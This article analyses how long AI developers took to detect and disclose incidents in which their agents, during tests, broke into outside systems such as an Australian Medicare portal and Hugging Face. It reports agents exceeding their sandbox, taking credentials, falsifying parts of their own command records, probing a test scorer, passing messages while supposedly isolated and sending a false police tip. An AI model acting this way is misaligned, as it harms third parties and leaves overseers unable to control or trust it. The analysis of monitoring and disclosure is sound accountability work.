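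In July OpenAI said that its models had broken in to get the solutions to a test. Wijk and colleagues later concluded that about 700 agents took part and that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. They also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records examined, making it look as if they had run a different command. A developer that relies on such records to spot an incident may therefore spot it late.

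OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They stand by those conclusions but admit that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators influenced some drafting and editing decisions.

According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigation. The next investigation should cover the developer's alerts, what staff decided after each one and when they told the victims, because Hugging Face's users and the Australian government most needed independent answers on those points.

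### The Medicare portal

In the Australian case, detection and notification were both slow. During an internal test, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on the released documents, dates the access to 19 June, Australian time. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, received OpenAI's email notification on 10 September, nearly 12 weeks later.

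The email came just under 83 days after the break-in. The usual figure of 84 days, as in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, runs from the date of the break-in in US time, 18 June, to the date of the email in Australian time.

OpenAI found the breach only because the Hugging Face incident had prompted it to search its billions of old training and test runs. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) dates the discovery to 11 August, perhaps because it used American time. Detection therefore took 54 days, and notification took another 29.

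Detection accounted for almost two thirds of the delay, although most of the public criticism was about the 29 days OpenAI took to notify Australia after finding the breach. If OpenAI had notified Australia three days after finding the breach, Australia would still have waited 57 days. If monitoring had caught the agent within a day and OpenAI had still taken 29 days to notify Australia, the wait would have been 30 days. With both improvements, it would have been four days.

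ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts". An error in the email weakens that explanation. The email said that OpenAI had found no evidence of the model accessing credentials, such as passwords or keys. But in a statement later that month, OpenAI listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). A notice in August saying that the company did not yet know would have been earlier and more accurate.

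OpenAI had moved faster in another case that summer. On 6 July, one day after opening the incident, it told JFrog, the maker of Artifactory, about a flaw its agents had exploited. Security teams have decades of practice in reporting software flaws to the makers, but much less in telling an outside organisation that their own company's model broke into its system. OpenAI seems to have treated the Australian breach as an ordinary software flaw. It reported a "security vulnerability" by email to an address where members of the public can send tips about such flaws.

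OpenAI had a more direct opportunity to disclose the breach on 1 September, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles. The breach did not come up, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which relays reporting by Guardian Australia. It is unclear whether Altman knew about it. If he did not, that is also worrying, because the company's security team had known about an intrusion into a government system for almost three weeks without telling him.

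The government then added its own delay. Services Australia checked the inbox once a day and began work on the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. It confirmed the flaw on 15 September and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency. The prime minister's office and the government's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after the email, three times as long as a 72-hour rule would give a company to complete its disclosure. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, admitted that the agency could manage the inbox better, but said it attracts hoaxes.

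The public learned of the breach on 23 September, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it in New York. A week earlier, OpenAI had launched its framework for disclosing misalignment with six cases, which did not include this one. The framework puts cases that affect a third party on a slow track, where OpenAI promises an initial notice "as soon as possible" but sets no deadline for it. These are the cases outsiders most want to know about, though there can be good reasons to let a victim fix a vulnerability before the public hears about it. The released messages show that government staff were also worried that OpenAI would publish before they were ready.

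### The Australian inquiry

A joint parliamentary committee on AI questioned OpenAI at a hearing in Sydney. Its chair, Jo Briskey, called the Medicare incident "utterly unacceptable", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected. He now thought it better "to inform even with partial information", and to make sure several parts of a government hear about an incident.

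Kwon's lesson is right, and the Hugging Face case supports it. OpenAI's staff contacted Hugging Face about the stolen credentials before they knew what had happened, and Hugging Face's reply helped them find out. Waiting for certainty before contacting the victim can slow an investigation, even when the wait is meant to protect it, because the victim holds part of the evidence.

Kwon also agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not sent the email. Albanese said that the government's investigation would examine how its own systems had missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). He had complained to Altman, who acknowledged that OpenAI's procedures were not good enough. OpenAI later apologised publicly.

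The week before the hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of old records for such cases, using around 7,000 processors, Information Age reports. The scale of the search helps explain why it took so long to find a breach from June, but not the weeks between finding it and writing to Services Australia. It also suggests that developers would do better to watch agents while they run than to look for the damage afterwards.

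A government taskforce is reviewing how Australia responds to AI-related cyber incidents, and its findings will inform legislation planned for 2027. Officials are considering whether anyone broke the law. The government is also considering a duty to report such incidents, which OpenAI said it would welcome. The law would need to name an office that must receive the reports and pass them on, because with only a deadline, OpenAI could have sent the same email to the same inbox in August and it might have waited there just as long.

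US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was firmer about who is responsible for incidents than about how quickly companies should disclose them. He insisted that creators are liable for what they build and would not let OpenAI blame "a bunch of agents" for the attack on Hugging Face, according to Thinkable Review's *Why We Must Tackle AI through Laws, not Bureaucratic Regulations*. Liability might make companies monitor their agents more closely, but it might also make them more hesitant to write to a victim before their lawyers have finished, which is roughly what went wrong in Australia.

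### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during tests that should have been offline. The earliest cases dated back to April, and Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The public therefore learned of the earliest case 91 to 120 days after it happened. Anthropic mainly blamed operational failures and faults in the software around the models, which does not establish when the company found the break-ins. Its disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's, so the Hugging Face case may have prompted Anthropic to search its records too.

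In the visa form incident, at least 123 days passed between the first applications in May and the disclosure in October. Hoefer's account gives no date for when Anthropic detected the episode or reported it to the government. If Anthropic had noticed the May applications promptly, it could probably have prevented those in August.

The false tip to the Philadelphia police is the clearest case of slow detection. A model sent the tip on 18 July, Anthropic noticed it 72 days later, and the police heard about the discovery in early October, probably within a week or so. The police criticised a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting the tip. With a stricter reporting deadline, they would have heard a few days earlier at most.

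Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, according to TechRadar. TechRadar did not separate the time Google took to detect the break-ins from the time it took to notify others, so it is impossible to say whether faster detection or faster notification would have helped. Meta said in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack that its models had also hacked real systems during testing, Axios reported on 26 August.

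### Who noticed first

Outsiders disclosed some of these incidents before the developer did. Hugging Face detected, stopped and disclosed the break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Third parties made the RubyGems intrusion public before OpenAI acknowledged it. Company officials already knew about the German wiki incident, but the public learned of it from Reuters. CNA reports that developers disclosed some other breakouts only after independent researchers had discovered them.

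The wiki case needs a different remedy from the others because OpenAI had noticed the incident but decided that it was not a security incident. Better monitoring would not have helped, and a disclosure deadline would have helped only if the law also covered that kind of event.

Victims cannot be relied on to detect and investigate incidents that developers have not disclosed. Even Hugging Face, a technology company with its own security team, had trouble investigating because the safety filters of frontier models blocked its attempts to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. It used its own open-source models instead. Services Australia noticed nothing for 83 days. The organisations worst at detecting an intruder depend most on being told, and they are also the least able to embarrass a developer that stays silent.

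### Testing two deadlines

New York's 72-hour and California's 15-day deadlines are useful benchmarks, although both are for telling the state rather than the victim, and California said its law did not cover the Hugging Face break-in. The table compares the time taken to first notify the victim with each deadline, counting from the event and then from detection. Only three cases have enough dates for this comparison.

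| | 72 hours from event | 15 days from event | 72 hours from detection | 15 days from detection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face | 6 days late | Met | Met | Met |
| Medicare portal | 80 days late | 68 days late | 26 days late | 14 days late |
| Philadelphia police | At least 72 days late | At least 60 days late | Met only if the notice came by 1 October | Met |

Google and Anthropic would also have missed both event deadlines in their other cases, unless they told the victims privately long before telling the public.

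A deadline that runs from the date of the event works poorly as a legal duty, because a company cannot report what it has not noticed, but it is useful for checking how well the company monitors its systems. A regulator could require every report to give the dates of the event and of its detection, and ask any developer with a gap of more than 15 days between them to explain why it did not detect the event sooner. Under that rule, Anthropic would have had to explain the 72 days in the Philadelphia case, even though it met the 15-day deadline for telling the police.

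Counting disclosure time from detection is fairer, but it gives companies a reason not to look for incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it searched its old records, and it was heavily criticised for what it did next. A developer that never searched would have had no detection date, and so would have faced no deadline or parliamentary hearing. A notification deadline therefore needs to come with duties to monitor agents and, after a serious incident, to search earlier runs.

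A wider definition of an incident might have helped Hugging Face more than a shorter deadline. On 5 July OpenAI knew that agents had taken over part of its internal network. This looks like a control incident under the federal guidance published in October, which does not require an outside victim. If a 72-hour reporting duty had covered such events, the report would have been due on 8 July, three days before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI might have filed it and carried on testing, but someone would have had to write down that supposedly isolated agents were passing messages to one another, which its leaders had missed.

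### The delays nobody has seen

These few cases come from five months of disclosures by four companies, and only a small share of incidents have public dates. OpenAI alone has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. METR had documented dozens more cases across all the major developers before most of the cases discussed here became public. The incidents with known dates are probably the more serious or newsworthy ones, and companies may handle those faster than the rest, or more slowly because their lawyers get involved.

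The sample also leaves out the longest delays, because it includes only incidents that have already become public. Suppose ten incidents happened on 1 June and became public one at a time, every 40 days, with the last disclosed after 400 days. Someone measuring on 1 December would know about only the first four and would calculate an average delay of 100 days, while the average for all ten would be 220.

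Recent incidents will always seem to have been disclosed quickly at first, because those with slower disclosures are not yet public. For example, an incident from October 2026 that is public by early December must have come out within about nine weeks. This could make developers seem to improve when they have not. A fair comparison of incidents before and after a new reporting law would have to wait until late disclosures had time to appear, and it would still miss any incident that a company never found or never disclosed.
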